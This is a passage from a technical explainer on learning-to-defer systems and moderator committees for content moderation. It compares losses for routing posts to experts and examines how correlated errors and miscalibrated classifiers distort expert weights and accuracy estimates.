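Dana's weight grows faster at first, although Eli is more accurate. As the weights rise, the committee's probability for posts that either of them flags also rises, so false alarms are penalized more heavily. With a step size of 0.1, Eli overtakes Dana after fewer than 20 steps, when both weights are a little under 0.5. Starting both at 0.5 would avoid the reversal.

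Different kinds of mistake can also reverse the order permanently, even in an ideal committee with no cap and a free intercept. If α is the share of offensive posts that an expert flags and β the share of harmless posts that the expert leaves alone, Balasubramanian and colleagues give the coefficient as

log[αβ / ((1 − α)(1 − β))].

The coefficient is 2.20 for Dana and 3.35 for Eli regardless of how common offensive posts are, but their accuracies change with the share of offensive posts. If 90% of the posts they see are offensive, Dana is right 86% of the time and Eli only 63.5%, yet Eli still has the larger coefficient. A flag from Eli is stronger evidence than one from Dana because Eli flags offensive posts 12 times as often as harmless ones, compared with less than twice as often for Dana.

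A less accurate expert can also get a larger coefficient when the labels are balanced. A moderator who flags 99% of offensive posts and half of the harmless ones is right 74.5% of the time and has a coefficient of 4.60. A moderator who is right 90% of the time on both kinds has a coefficient of 4.39. The less accurate moderator almost never misses an offensive post, so their vote of "not offensive" is nearly conclusive.

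### Experts who make the same mistakes

Correlated experts share the weight that one of them would get alone. Suppose Finn and Gita learned the job together, always vote alike, and are each right 80% of the time. Hugo, whose mistakes are independent of theirs, is right 75% of the time. The two labels are equally common, and each expert's accuracy is the same on both.

Gita always votes the same way as Finn, so the loss depends only on the sum of their weights. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so if they start equal, they stay equal. The table shows the weights with the lowest loss in three versions of the committee.

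| Version | Finn | Gita | Hugo | Committee's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free intercept, no cap | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 80% |
| Weights between 0 and 1 (2021) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 77.5% |
| Weights that sum to 1 (2022) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 80% |

Hugo has the largest weight in every version, although he is the least accurate of the three. More training will not change this, because these weights already minimize the loss. In two of the versions, the committee is still as accurate as Finn and Gita, because together they outweigh Hugo.

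The 2021 version loses 2.5 percentage points because of its fixed intercept. Hugo's weight of 0.57 is more than one half, so his vote alone is enough to label a post offensive. When he flags a post that Finn and Gita both consider harmless, the true probability that it is offensive is only 43%.

Finn and Gita have identical records, but if they start with different weights, the difference persists as long as neither weight reaches 0 or 1. For example, if Finn starts at 0.5 and Gita at 0, the 2021 version ends with weights of about 0.68 for Finn and 0.18 for Gita.

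*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes the opposite problem, which arises when a designer sets each person's weight from that person's accuracy alone. In its example, 3,000 voters are each right 52.5% of the time and one voter is right 73.1% of the time, so their log-odds weights are 0.1 and 1. If the 3,000 always vote alike, they provide only as much information as one of them and should have a combined weight of 0.1. Weighting them separately gives them a total of 300, and any eleven of them would be enough to outvote the more accurate voter.

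For groups like this, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs whose members influence or resemble one another. The designer finds the best rule within each bloc, calculates the bloc's accuracy under that rule, and gives the bloc a single log-odds weight. Shapley and Grofman expect this to be close to optimal if any correlation between blocs is small.

When experts are partly correlated, there is also a limit to how much extra experts can add. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), the combined evidence from many similar experts who state probabilities levels off at 1/ρ times that of one expert, where ρ is the correlation between any two. At a correlation of 0.5, even a very large group provides no more evidence than two independent experts. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to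 0.79 between experts' judgements in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The correlation between their mistakes could be much lower, because accurate experts agree partly because they are right.

A weaker expert is more likely to get more weight than a stronger one if the best experts also make the most similar errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate language models had more strongly correlated errors. A committee of such models could split weight among several strong members, leaving each with less than a weaker member that makes different errors. Human moderators may not follow the same pattern.

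When experts' votes are correlated, the best weight for a fairly accurate expert can be negative, so individual accuracies may not determine even the sign of a weight. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an artificial example with three judges, two of whom tend to vote alike while the other tends to disagree with them. With balanced labels, their figures imply accuracies of about 18%, 68% and 14%. The ideal coefficients are −0.26, −2.13 and −6.27, so the only judge who beats guessing has a negative coefficient, and the coefficient largest in magnitude belongs to a judge who is wrong more than four times out of five. For one pattern of votes, the true probability of label 1 is 3.8%, but a calculation that assumes independence puts it at 96.8%.

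The same researchers tested six language models as judges of relevance, toxicity and summaries. Methods that allowed for correlation were right on 90%, 79% and 68% of cases, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. These methods learned without true labels. A committee trained on true labels does not assume independence, because gradient descent fits all the weights together, which is why Finn and Gita share their weight. But the committee can only add up votes, and if experts are more strongly correlated on offensive posts than on harmless ones, the best rule also needs a term for each pair of experts who vote alike.

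Linear models can also give a large weight to an input that contains no information about the answer. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), one input is the signal plus some noise and the other is the noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so both get weights of the same size. A committee whose weights cannot go below zero cannot subtract, but if the second input were the noise with its sign reversed, adding the two inputs with weights of 1 and 1 would recover the signal. A moderator whose votes contain little information about the label could therefore receive weight for cancelling a colleague's bias.

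### Deferrers that cannot separate specialists

A deferrer must also be flexible enough to give specialists the right weights. In the three-cluster simulation, the clusters lie along a diagonal, with the classifier's at one end, one specialist's in the middle and the other specialist's at the far end. A weight that is a linear function of the features can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same along that diagonal, so it can't be high in the middle and low at both ends. The middle specialist therefore gets either too little weight in the middle cluster or some weight in a cluster where they are guessing. A neural network can learn a weight that peaks in the middle, if it has enough examples.

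A more flexible deferrer doesn't help if the features leave out the information that distinguishes one specialist's cases from another's. If a platform removed dialect from its data, any deferrer would have to give Ben the same weight on two otherwise identical posts, even if only one were in a dialect he knows.

### Choosing whom to ask

In the 2021 version of the committee with Finn, Gita and Hugo, a platform that consulted only the person with the largest weight would always ask Hugo, who is right 75% of the time. Drawing one person at random in proportion to the weights, as Keswani and colleagues did on the three clusters, selects Finn or Gita about 60% of the time, because their combined weight is larger than Hugo's, and raises accuracy to 78%. Asking Finn every time would give 80%.

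Setting each weight from that expert's own accuracy would rank the three correctly but make the committee overconfident. When all three vote "offensive", log-odds weights that ignore the correlation give a probability of 98%, when the true probability is 92%. The platform could keep the committee weights for combining votes and estimate each expert's accuracy separately to decide whom to ask. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) similarly recommends interpreting the prediction accuracy of linear models of brain activity but not their individual weights.

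## Losses that train a router to pick the most accurate expert

A router needs to score each expert only by how often that expert is right. Committee weights also depend on which experts make the same mistakes, so researchers designed other losses for routing. Mozannar and Sontag's loss treats "ask the expert" as one more label, and Verma and colleagues extended this idea to several experts.

With two labels and three moderators, the list has five options: "offensive", "not offensive", "ask Ana", "ask Ben" and "ask Carla". A neural network scores each option from the features of the post. If the highest-scoring option is a label, the classifier gives that label as its answer; otherwise, the post goes to the chosen moderator. The system never adds up the scores of different moderators, so two of them cannot outvote a third.

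### From counting errors to the softmax loss

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, derive this kind of loss directly from the error count. On any past post, the correct options are the true label and every expert who answered correctly. Suppose a post is offensive and only Ben and Carla said so. Three of the five options are then correct. The router leaves two correct options unpicked if it picks one of them, and three if it picks a wrong option. The error, 0 or 1, is therefore the number of unpicked correct options minus the number of experts who were right. The router can't change how many experts were right, so it makes the fewest errors when it leaves the fewest correct options unpicked.

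Gradient descent needs a smooth version of this count. The softmax function turns the five scores into shares that add up to one. Verma and colleagues' softmax loss replaces each correct option's contribution to the count with the negative logarithm of its share q:

loss = −log q(true label) − sum of log q(expert) over the experts who were right.

The first term appears for every post and trains the classifier. The second part has one term for each expert who was right. Experts who were wrong have no term, but their scores still fall because the shares must add up to one.

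To find the minimum, take many posts with the same features *x*. The term for label *k* appears with frequency ηₖ(*x*), the probability of that label, and the term for expert *j* appears with frequency αⱼ(*x*), the expert's conditional accuracy. A weighted sum of negative logarithms is lowest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The label probabilities add up to 1, so the total weight is 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies, and at the minimum

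share of expert *j* = αⱼ(*x*) / (1 + α₁(*x*) + … + α_J(*x*)).

The share of label *k* is ηₖ(*x*) divided by the same total. Because all the shares have the same denominator, the option with the largest share is the most likely to be right, and choosing it is the best possible routing rule.

Verma and colleagues assume in their proof that the experts are independent, but the result holds without this assumption. The loss has a separate term for each expert, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however strongly the experts' mistakes are correlated.

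### The one-vs-all loss

The second loss of Verma and colleagues, called one-vs-all, treats each option as a separate yes-or-no problem. In its usual form, it adds log(1 + e^(−g)) for every correct option and log(1 + e^g) for every incorrect one, where g is the option's score. For the post that only Ben and Carla got right, the loss falls as the scores of "offensive", "ask Ben" and "ask Carla" rise and as the scores of "not offensive" and "ask Ana" drop.

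No term contains two scores, so each option has its own minimum. For expert *j*, it is the score at which

1 / (1 + e^(−g)) = αⱼ(*x*).

This loss therefore gives each expert's conditional accuracy, α, and a higher score always means a higher accuracy. The raw score is log(α/(1 − α)), the same log-odds that give the best committee weights for independent experts. Here the formula also holds for correlated experts, because each score depends only on that expert's record.

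The table shows both minima for the joke in dialect from the first section.

| Option | Chance of being right | Softmax share | One-vs-all raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely label | 0.74 | 0.221 | 1.05 |
| Less likely label | 0.26 | 0.078 | −1.05 |
| Ask Ana | 0.70 | 0.209 | 0.85 |
| Ask Ben | 0.85 | 0.254 | 1.73 |
| Ask Carla | 0.80 | 0.239 | 1.39 |

A router trained with either loss sends the post to Ben and ranks Carla second. If a fourth moderator with an accuracy of 0.80 joined, Ben's softmax share would fall to 0.205, but the order would stay the same. His one-vs-all score would not change.

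### Why the mixture-of-experts loss can choose the wrong expert

Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, had already trained a router for several experts, using a mixture-of-experts loss. Their system gives the classifier and each expert a weight, and the weights add up to one. The team's probability for the true label is

P = (classifier's weight × its probability for the true label) + (total weight of the experts who were right),

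and the loss is −log P. In use, the case goes to whoever has the largest weight.

A derivation like the one for the committee shows that each training step on this loss raises the score behind a correct expert's weight w by the step size times w(1 − P)/P, and lowers an incorrect expert's score by the step size times w. But the loss measures the quality of the members' blend, while the router uses only one member. A member can therefore get a large weight by being right when the others are wrong, even if it is less accurate overall.

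Finn, Gita and Hugo from the previous section show the effect. Finn and Gita always give the same answer and are right 80% of the time, Hugo is independently right 75% of the time, and the classifier can only guess between two equally common labels. Finn and Gita are right and Hugo is wrong on 20% of posts, and the reverse happens on 15%. Adding half the classifier's weight to the pair's total weight gives one sum, and adding it to Hugo's weight gives another. The loss is lowest when these sums are in the ratio 20 to 15. Since they add to 1, they are 0.571 and 0.429. All three experts are right on 60% of posts and all wrong on 5%, which sets half the classifier's weight at 5/65, or 0.077. Subtracting this from each sum leaves a total weight of 0.495 for the pair and 0.352 for Hugo.

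| | Chance of being right | Mixture weight | Softmax share | One-vs-all estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 80% | 0.247 | 0.239 | 0.80 |
| Gita | 80% | 0.247 | 0.239 | 0.80 |
| Hugo | 75% | 0.352 | 0.224 | 0.75 |
| Classifier | 50% | 0.154 | 0.149 per label | 0.50 per label |

A router trained with the mixture loss sends every post to Hugo, while a router trained with either of the other two losses sends every post to Finn or Gita. The mixture loss is therefore inconsistent, because even with unlimited data and no limit on the model, minimizing it exactly gives 75% accuracy when 80% is possible. Splitting the pair's weight unevenly would give the same loss, and Finn would get more weight than Hugo if he had more than 71% of the pair's total. But if Finn and Gita disagreed on even a few posts while staying equally accurate, the even split would be the only minimum, and Hugo would still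 have the most weight. If all three experts made mistakes independently, the most accurate one would get at least as much weight as any other, by the same swapping argument as for the committee.

Verma and colleagues give a different proof in their appendix, using a single kind of post, two possible labels and one expert who is always right. The expert gets a weight just below one half, the classifier gets the rest, and the classifier always predicts the first label. The system therefore never defers to the expert and mislabels every post whose correct label is the second. Its loss can still be small, because the expert's weight counts towards P even without deferral.

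The construction shows the mismatch between the blend and the router, but it does not prove inconsistency. The proof keeps the loss close to its minimum of zero by making the second label rarer as the permitted gap shrinks, whereas consistency concerns one fixed distribution. If 30% of the posts have the second label, any system that gives the classifier more weight than the expert has a loss of at least 0.21, so a system trained to a loss close enough to zero must defer to the expert. The proof also uses a logarithm inequality in the wrong direction. Its conclusion is correct, but proving it requires an example like the one with Finn, Gita and Hugo.

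Mozannar and Sontag had proved a similar result for a related loss with one expert, a weighted average of the classifier's loss and the expert's errors. These two parts are on different scales. On the joke in dialect, the classifier is wrong 26% of the time and Ana 30%, but the classifier's logarithmic loss is at best 0.57, while Ana's errors count as 0.30. Training would therefore favour Ana, although she is less accurate. Mozannar and Sontag also proved that this loss does find a perfect solution when the models can represent one.

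An inconsistent loss can still work well on data where its weakness does not matter. Hemmer and colleagues tested theirs on 24,783 tweets with 2 to 20 simulated moderators, most of them better on one dialect and the rest on another. It beat the weights of Keswani and colleagues by 3.66% on average. However, Keswani and colleagues had designed those weights for a vote, and Hemmer and colleagues sent each tweet to the moderator with the largest weight, so the comparison doesn't show which system would be more accurate if the moderators voted.

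### How close training must come to the minimum

A loss slightly above the minimum can change the ranking. On the joke in dialect, the lowest possible softmax loss is about 5.19, and giving Ben and Carla equal shares would raise it by only 0.0008. From there, the slightest further error would send these posts to Carla, who is wrong five percentage points more often. Under the one-vs-all loss, a tie between them raises the loss by about 0.0043, which is nearly six times as much but still only 0.16% of that loss's minimum.

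Mao, Mohri and Zhong's 2023 paper also gives a bound that covers approximate solutions. If the family of models contains the best possible solution and the average softmax loss is within ε of its minimum, the error rate of a system with J experts is within

(J + 1)√(2ε)

of the best possible. With three experts, guaranteeing an error rate within one percentage point of the best requires ε to be about 0.000003. With ten experts, it has to be about 0.0000004. The bound covers the worst case, so a system may do much better than this, but it gives little assurance about a network that someone has trained for a few hours.

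Limited data can also reverse the ranking, even if training finds the loss's exact minimum on the available records. Suppose Ben and Carla have each labelled 100 jokes in dialect and make their mistakes independently. Carla is less accurate, but her record would be at least as good as Ben's about one time in five. In those cases the loss would rank them equally or put Carla first, because it depends only on the recorded answers.

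Verma and colleagues' experiments show that a consistent loss does not guarantee a good system. They trained systems with 2 to 10 simulated experts to classify hate speech, skin lesions and galaxies. The softmax, one-vs-all and mixture losses gave similar accuracy on hate speech. On the other two tasks, the softmax and mixture systems sometimes did worse than a classifier with no experts, but the one-vs-all system never did. The softmax and one-vs-all losses are both consistent, so the difference between them must come from something else, such as how the scores change during training.

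### Guarantees for restricted models

Real models belong to a restricted class, such as linear functions or networks of a fixed size, so researchers also test losses for realizable consistency. A loss passes this test if minimizing it within the class finds a model that produces a system with no mistakes whenever the class contains such a model.

According to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), both losses of Verma and colleagues fail this test, even with one expert. The softmax loss can fail because it penalizes uneven shares between correct choices. On a post where the true label and Ben are both correct choices, the loss is lowest, at 1.39, when each has a share of one half. A router that gives Ben 99% and the label 1% makes no mistake, but its loss is 4.6. A fully flexible model can even out these shares without affecting any other post, but a restricted model may have to make a mistake on another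 post to do so. The version of the restricted model with the lowest loss may make that mistake.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong propose a family of losses that pass the test when there are at least two experts. The simplest member looks complicated in their paper, but Montreuil and colleagues write it as

loss = 1 − (total share of all the correct options).

This is the error rate of a router that picks each option with probability equal to its share. A router that gives Ben 99% and the label 1% now has a loss of zero on that post. If a perfect model exists, multiplying all its scores by a large number moves nearly the whole share onto one correct option for every post, so the loss approaches zero. The method needs a class of models that allows this scaling, such as linear functions and many neural networks.

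The new loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense, but its minimum contains less information. On the joke in dialect, the loss is lowest when Ben's share is 1 and every other share is 0. A platform could not use these shares to choose a replacement when Ben is off duty, whereas the softmax and one-vs-all scores would rank Carla next.

In a simulation where a linear model could get every case right, the new losses came close to 100% accuracy, while the softmax-type losses of Verma and colleagues and of the 2023 paper did not. On four standard image datasets, the differences were small. On photographs of house numbers, the new loss reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 95.9% and 95.8% for the two older ones, but it sent 73% of the images to experts, compared with 35% and 21%. The experts were simulated. With human experts, a platform would pay for two to three times as much work and gain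 almost no accuracy.

### Training the router after the classifier

All the losses so far train the classifier and the router together. This is impractical when the classifier is a large model that takes weeks or months to retrain. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues, 2023) proposed training the classifier first, in the ordinary way, then keeping it fixed while the router learns.

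In the second stage, the list contains one option for the classifier and one for each expert. The classifier's option has a fixed score, the highest it gave to any label, and training adjusts only the experts' scores. With a logarithmic loss and no consultation fees, the loss adds −log of an option's share whenever that option was right. At the minimum, each share is again proportional to the option's chance of being right. On the joke in dialect, the classifier gets 0.74/3.09 = 0.24 and Ben gets 0.85/3.09 = 0.28, where 0.74 is the classifier's actual accuracy on such posts. If the classifier were overconfident, a flexible router would learn to raise the experts' scores to compensate.

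The two-stage method keeps the ranking of experts correct, but the classifier can no longer concentrate on the cases the experts find difficult. The method still helps when the classifier is weak. Mao and colleagues tested it with a small image classifier and three larger networks as experts. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy rose from 70.6% for the classifier alone to 72.6% with one expert, 75.8% with two and 77.7% with three. When each consultation also carried a penalty of 0.30 to 0.34 of a mistake, three experts raised accuracy only to 72.4%.

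The 2023 two-stage loss passes the test for restricted models only when the penalty for asking an expert is constant, so the guarantee does not cover penalties that depend on whether the expert is right. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) propose a replacement that does. They count the fixed classifier as one of the experts and, when there are more than two experts in total, assume that at most one is right on any case. Their experiment met this condition by design, because each of its three experts covered a separate group of classes. Human moderators would rarely meet it, because two or more are often right about the same post.

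## Miscalibrated classifiers and accuracy estimates

An overconfident classifier can keep posts that an expert would answer better. Suppose it assigns 95% confidence to its answers on a kind of post where it is right 75% of the time, and Ben is right 85% of the time. The system never asks Ben, so it gets 250 of every 1,000 such posts wrong instead of 150.

An underconfident classifier causes the opposite mistake. If its confidence is 70% on posts it classifies correctly 90% of the time, the system sends them to Carla, who is right 80% of the time. The error rate on those posts doubles from 10% to 20%, and the platform also pays for Carla's time.

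Many calibration errors don't affect routing. If a classifier is right 75% of the time but its confidence is 84%, the system still defers to Ben. When the estimates of the experts' accuracy are exact, a wrong choice lowers accuracy by at most the classifier's calibration error. In Ben's example, the classifier's confidence is off by 20 percentage points, and the system loses 10 points of accuracy.

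Errors of this size are common in language models that moderate content. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. All six were overconfident, with errors from about 13 to 37 percentage points.

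The average doesn't show which posts a router would handle badly. Llama-3.1-8B, the worst calibrated, was off by only 3 points on harmful items but by 73 points on harmless ones, and it flagged 85% of the harmless items. A router that relied on its confidence would not send those posts to moderators who could clear them. OLMo-2-7B was much better calibrated overall, but it missed 54% of the harmful items.

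### What temperature scaling can repair

The standard repair, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of the classifier's probability by a constant T. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) gives the formula for a probability p as

new p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = log(p/(1 − p)).

A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away. The designer picks the temperature with the lowest logarithmic loss on labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.

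In Ben's example, T = 2.68 turns 95% into 75%, so Ben now gets those posts. The same temperature turns 99% into 84.7% and 99.9% into 92.9%. Before the repair, the system kept any post with a classifier probability above 85%. Now it keeps a post only if the original probability is above about 99.05%.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the classifier's answers or how its cases rank by confidence, so it has no effect on a platform that simply sends people the 20% of posts with the lowest confidence. Hu found that fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left the labels and the ranking unchanged. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* found a neutral to negative effect on deferral when the task was to label each pixel of an image. A learning-to-defer system has more to gain because it compares the classifier's probability with the expert's accuracy,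 which the scaling does not change.

Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that temperature scaling cannot calibrate a model whose confidence stays above one half while its accuracy is below one half. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, which never changes their sign, so the confidence stays above one half. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can bring the confidence below one half.

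In Shen's tests of eleven small models on two sets of questions, Platt scaling brought the calibration error as low as 2 points. Shen also checked whether each model could answer some questions alone with a statistical guarantee on its error rate. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified when the error limit was 20%, and none did when it was 10%. Calibration makes it easier to see when a model is likely to be wrong, but doesn't reduce how often it is wrong.

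### Calibration within groups of cases

Even a classifier that passes the usual calibration test can cause a router to keep posts it should send to an expert. Suppose the classifier gives its answers 80% confidence on two equally common kinds of post, and is right on 95% of the plain insults and 65% of the jokes in dialect. Its average accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, so it counts as calibrated. Carla is right on 75% of each kind. The system keeps every post because 80% is higher than 75%, but sending Carla the jokes would raise its overall accuracy from 80% to 85%. Temperature scaling cannot separate the two kinds, because it changes both 80% scores by the same amount.

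Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, define calibration relative to a division of cases into groups. A predictor is calibrated for a division if its predicted probability in each group matches the outcome's frequency in that group. Divisions range from the coarsest, a single group of all cases, to the finest, a separate group for each set of features. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues prove that delegation moves the burden of calibration onto the rule that decides who answers. That rule must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases on which each team member is better.

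A designer could meet this demand in the example by fitting a separate temperature for each dialect, if each has enough labelled posts. But Nalisnick and colleagues show that this can be impossible when the human uses information that the system cannot observe. Suppose Ben is right on every joke from his home city and on 60% of the others. If the two kinds are equally common and the features don't include the city, his accuracy conditional on the features is 80%. If the classifier is right on 85% of both kinds, a perfectly calibrated router gives every joke to the classifier, although giving Ben the jokes from his city would raise accuracy to 92.5%.

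### The classifier as a committee member

In Keswani and colleagues' committee, the classifier's confidence also affects training. The update for its weight is 2α₂(Y − Ŷ)v, where v is the probability it gives to "offensive". On an offensive post, an output of 0.95 therefore raises the weight almost twice as much as an output of 0.50.

Two classifiers give identical answers and are right 75% of the time on each label, but one assigns its answers a probability of 75% and the other 95%. With balanced labels and all weights at zero, the average first step, leaving out the factor 2α₂, is 0.178 for the calibrated classifier and 0.228 for the overconfident one. The overconfident classifier gains 28% more weight on that step despite being no more accurate.

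The classifier's overconfidence also changes the residual Y − Ŷ, which scales every moderator's update. The table shows an offensive post that Ben flags and the other moderators do not. The classifier's weight is 1, Ben's is 0.30, α₂ is 1 and the step size is 0.1.

| Classifier's probability for "offensive" | Committee's probability | Ben's gain in weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.818 | 0.036 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
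| 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.095 |
| 0.05 | 0.426 | 0.115 |

With the calibrated classifier, whose outputs are 0.75 and 0.25, Ben gains about twice as much when the classifier is wrong as when it is right. With the overconfident classifier, the ratio is about three to one. Overconfidence therefore shifts weight towards moderators who catch the classifier's mistakes, even if others are right more often overall.

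The committee's loss can itself make the classifier overconfident. When α₁ is zero, as in the three-cluster simulation, the classifier is trained only on the committee's loss. If the classifier has a weight of 1 and every other member has a weight of 0, the committee's probability can range only from 27% to 73%. The loss is then lowest when the classifier outputs 100% for a kind of post that is offensive 75% of the time, and 70% for a kind that is offensive 60% of the time. Including the classifier's own loss brings these outputs closer to the true frequencies but doesn't fully correct them. A platform should recalibrate such a classifier before comparing its output with a moderator's accuracy.

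At the start of training, the classifier has the opposite problem. It assigns a probability of about 50% to every post, so with balanced labels and zero weights its average first step is 0.116, compared with 0.266 for a moderator who is right 80% of the time on each label.

The head start that Keswani and colleagues propose lets the classifier learn despite its low weight, but it slows the deferrer's learning. Their simulation with biased moderators uses c = 0.5 and 100 steps. With these settings, the factor α₂ = 1 − t^(−c) averages 0.81, so the deferrer loses the equivalent of about 19 steps. Over 3,000 steps with the same c, α₂ would average 0.96.

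Their alternative trains the deferrer only on posts the classifier gets wrong. On each of these posts, the update formula lowers the classifier's weight relative to every moderator who was right. The training data excludes the posts the classifier handles well, so it gives the deferrer no direct evidence of which posts to leave to the classifier.

In the simulation with biased moderators, the classifier's weight was a poor guide to its accuracy. The classifier received only about 5% of the total weight, close to an equal share among 21 members, although a classifier trained alone was right 89% of the time and the simulated moderators were designed to average about 76%. The loss also penalized consulting moderators but not using the classifier.

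### Accuracy estimates from softmax shares

With the softmax loss, the system must calculate each expert's accuracy from the score shares. At the minimum, dividing an expert's share by the labels' combined share cancels their common denominator and gives the expert's accuracy. This is the estimate that Verma and colleagues use:

estimated accuracy = expert's share / (1 − sum of all experts' shares).

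Suppose two experts have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.60. Their correct shares are 0.333 and 0.25, which leaves 0.417 for the labels. An expert's estimated accuracy is their share divided by the labels' share, so the first expert's estimate is 0.333/0.417, or 0.80. If training instead gives the second expert a share of 0.32 and the first expert's share stays the same, the labels' share falls to 0.347. The first expert's estimate then rises from 0.80 to 0.96, even though that expert's share is still correct, and the second expert's rises from 0.60 to 0.92.

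Verma and colleagues warn that errors are likely to spread in this way because each estimate depends on every expert's share. However, the errors spread only through the labels' scores. Each estimate equals the exponential of the expert's raw score divided by the sum of the exponentials of the labels' raw scores, and the other experts' scores cancel out. If only the second expert's score were too high, the first expert's share and the labels' share would shrink in proportion, and the first estimate would stay at 0.80. But all the estimates have the same denominator, so if training makes the labels' scores too low, every expert looks too accurate.

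Verma and colleagues tested whether errors spread between experts' accuracy estimates, using four simulated experts on CIFAR-10. One expert always guessed. Across runs, they raised the accuracy of the other three on half of the classes from 20% to 95%. Under the softmax loss, the calibration error for the guesser rose with the others' accuracy, except for a dip at 80%. Under the one-vs-all loss, which estimates each expert's accuracy from that expert's score alone, the estimate for the guesser stayed accurate throughout.

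The softmax estimate can also exceed 1, which happens whenever an expert's share is larger than the labels' combined share. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the estimate reaches 1 if training moves 0.056 of the total from the labels to the expert. With ten such experts, moving 0.020 from the labels and dividing it equally among the experts is enough to bring all ten estimates to 1.

Accuracy estimates above 1, which are impossible, are common in practice. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes of image and 20% on the other five. The estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Rounding these values down to 1 makes them valid probabilities, but the system then treats the expert as infallible on images where the true accuracy is at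 most about 75%.

### When wrong estimates change decisions

Inflated estimates do not change the experts' ranking as long as the shares stay in the right order. In the two-expert example, the first expert still has the larger share, 0.333 against 0.32.

The error can still change whether the system defers to that expert. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, its best label should have a share of 0.375, and the system should keep the post. The error lowers that share to 0.312, so the system sends the post to an expert who is right 80% of the time. If the classifier is right 70% of the time, the system correctly defers with or without the error.

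Inflated accuracy estimates can cause errors in other uses even when they rank the experts correctly. A platform that lets moderators decide alone only if their estimated accuracy is above 90% would let the first expert do so, although that expert's true accuracy is 80%. The estimates can also lead a platform to consult an expert when it shouldn't. Suppose the classifier is right 70% of the time and asking the expert carries a penalty of 0.15. The expert's true net score is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, so the classifier should answer. The inflated estimate gives 0.96 − 0.15 = 0.81, so the platform asks the expert and incurs a penalty of 0.15 for a 0.10 gain in accuracy. If the interface shows the estimate, users see 96% next to an answer that has an 80% chance of being right.

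The estimates can also determine how many experts the system consults. Verma and colleagues used them to build a set of experts for each image, meant to contain the best expert with a chosen probability. Their simplest method selected too many experts under both losses, but the sets from the one-vs-all loss were much closer to the right size. A version with extra regularization worked nearly perfectly with either loss, so a suitable selection rule can make up for some miscalibration.

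### Measured errors and the asymmetric softmax

In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer, by Yuzhou Cao and colleagues, traces the unbounded estimates to a different cause, the symmetric treatment of labels and experts. The paper proves that any loss of the standard form with this symmetry has the problem, whether or not it uses a softmax. Capping the estimate at 1 helps little, because 1 is still far too high for most experts and the system has no way to determine the correct lower value.

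Their replacement, the asymmetric softmax, calculates the label probabilities from the labels' scores alone. To estimate an expert's accuracy, let E be e raised to the expert's score, and let R be the sum of the same exponentials for every label except the highest-scoring one. The estimate is

E / (E + R).

This always lies between 0 and 1. If M is the exponential for the highest-scoring label, that label's probability is M/(M + R). The expert's estimate is therefore higher than the label's probability exactly when the expert's score is higher than the label's, so picking the highest score still gives the right decision.

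The table compares calibration errors for the experts' estimated accuracy, in percentage points. Estimates above 1 count as 1.

| Source and task | Softmax | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Nalisnick: CIFAR-10, one simulated expert | 7.6 | 3.0 | |
| Verma and colleagues: CIFAR-10, 4 to 20 identical simulated experts | about 4.5 | about 2 | |
| Cao and colleagues: hate speech, one expert | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
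| Cao and colleagues: ImageNet-16H, one expert | 22.9 | 11.6 | 8.1 |

ImageNet-16H, a set of images with human labels, produced the largest errors in the table. The figure of 7.6 may also be too low for the run in which 39.4% of the estimates were above 1, because a gap of 25 points on that many images would by itself contribute nearly 10 points.

Better calibration does not always lead to fewer mistakes. On hate speech, the one-vs-all system had less than half the softmax system's calibration error but got 9.6% of posts wrong, compared with 8.7% for softmax. The asymmetric softmax got 8.1% wrong and left 82% of posts to the classifier, while the ordinary softmax left 70%. In the test with identical experts, one-vs-all was more accurate with up to about 12 experts, but softmax was more accurate with 20, despite its worse calibration.

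The remaining errors are harder to correct after training with the ordinary softmax than with one-vs-all. Verma and Nalisnick knew of no general procedure for correcting the softmax estimates, because the scores depend on each other. With one-vs-all, they applied temperature scaling to the expert's score, which slightly improved the system's accuracy. The temperature can't be the same for every score, because dividing the experts' and labels' scores by the same number doesn't change which one is highest.

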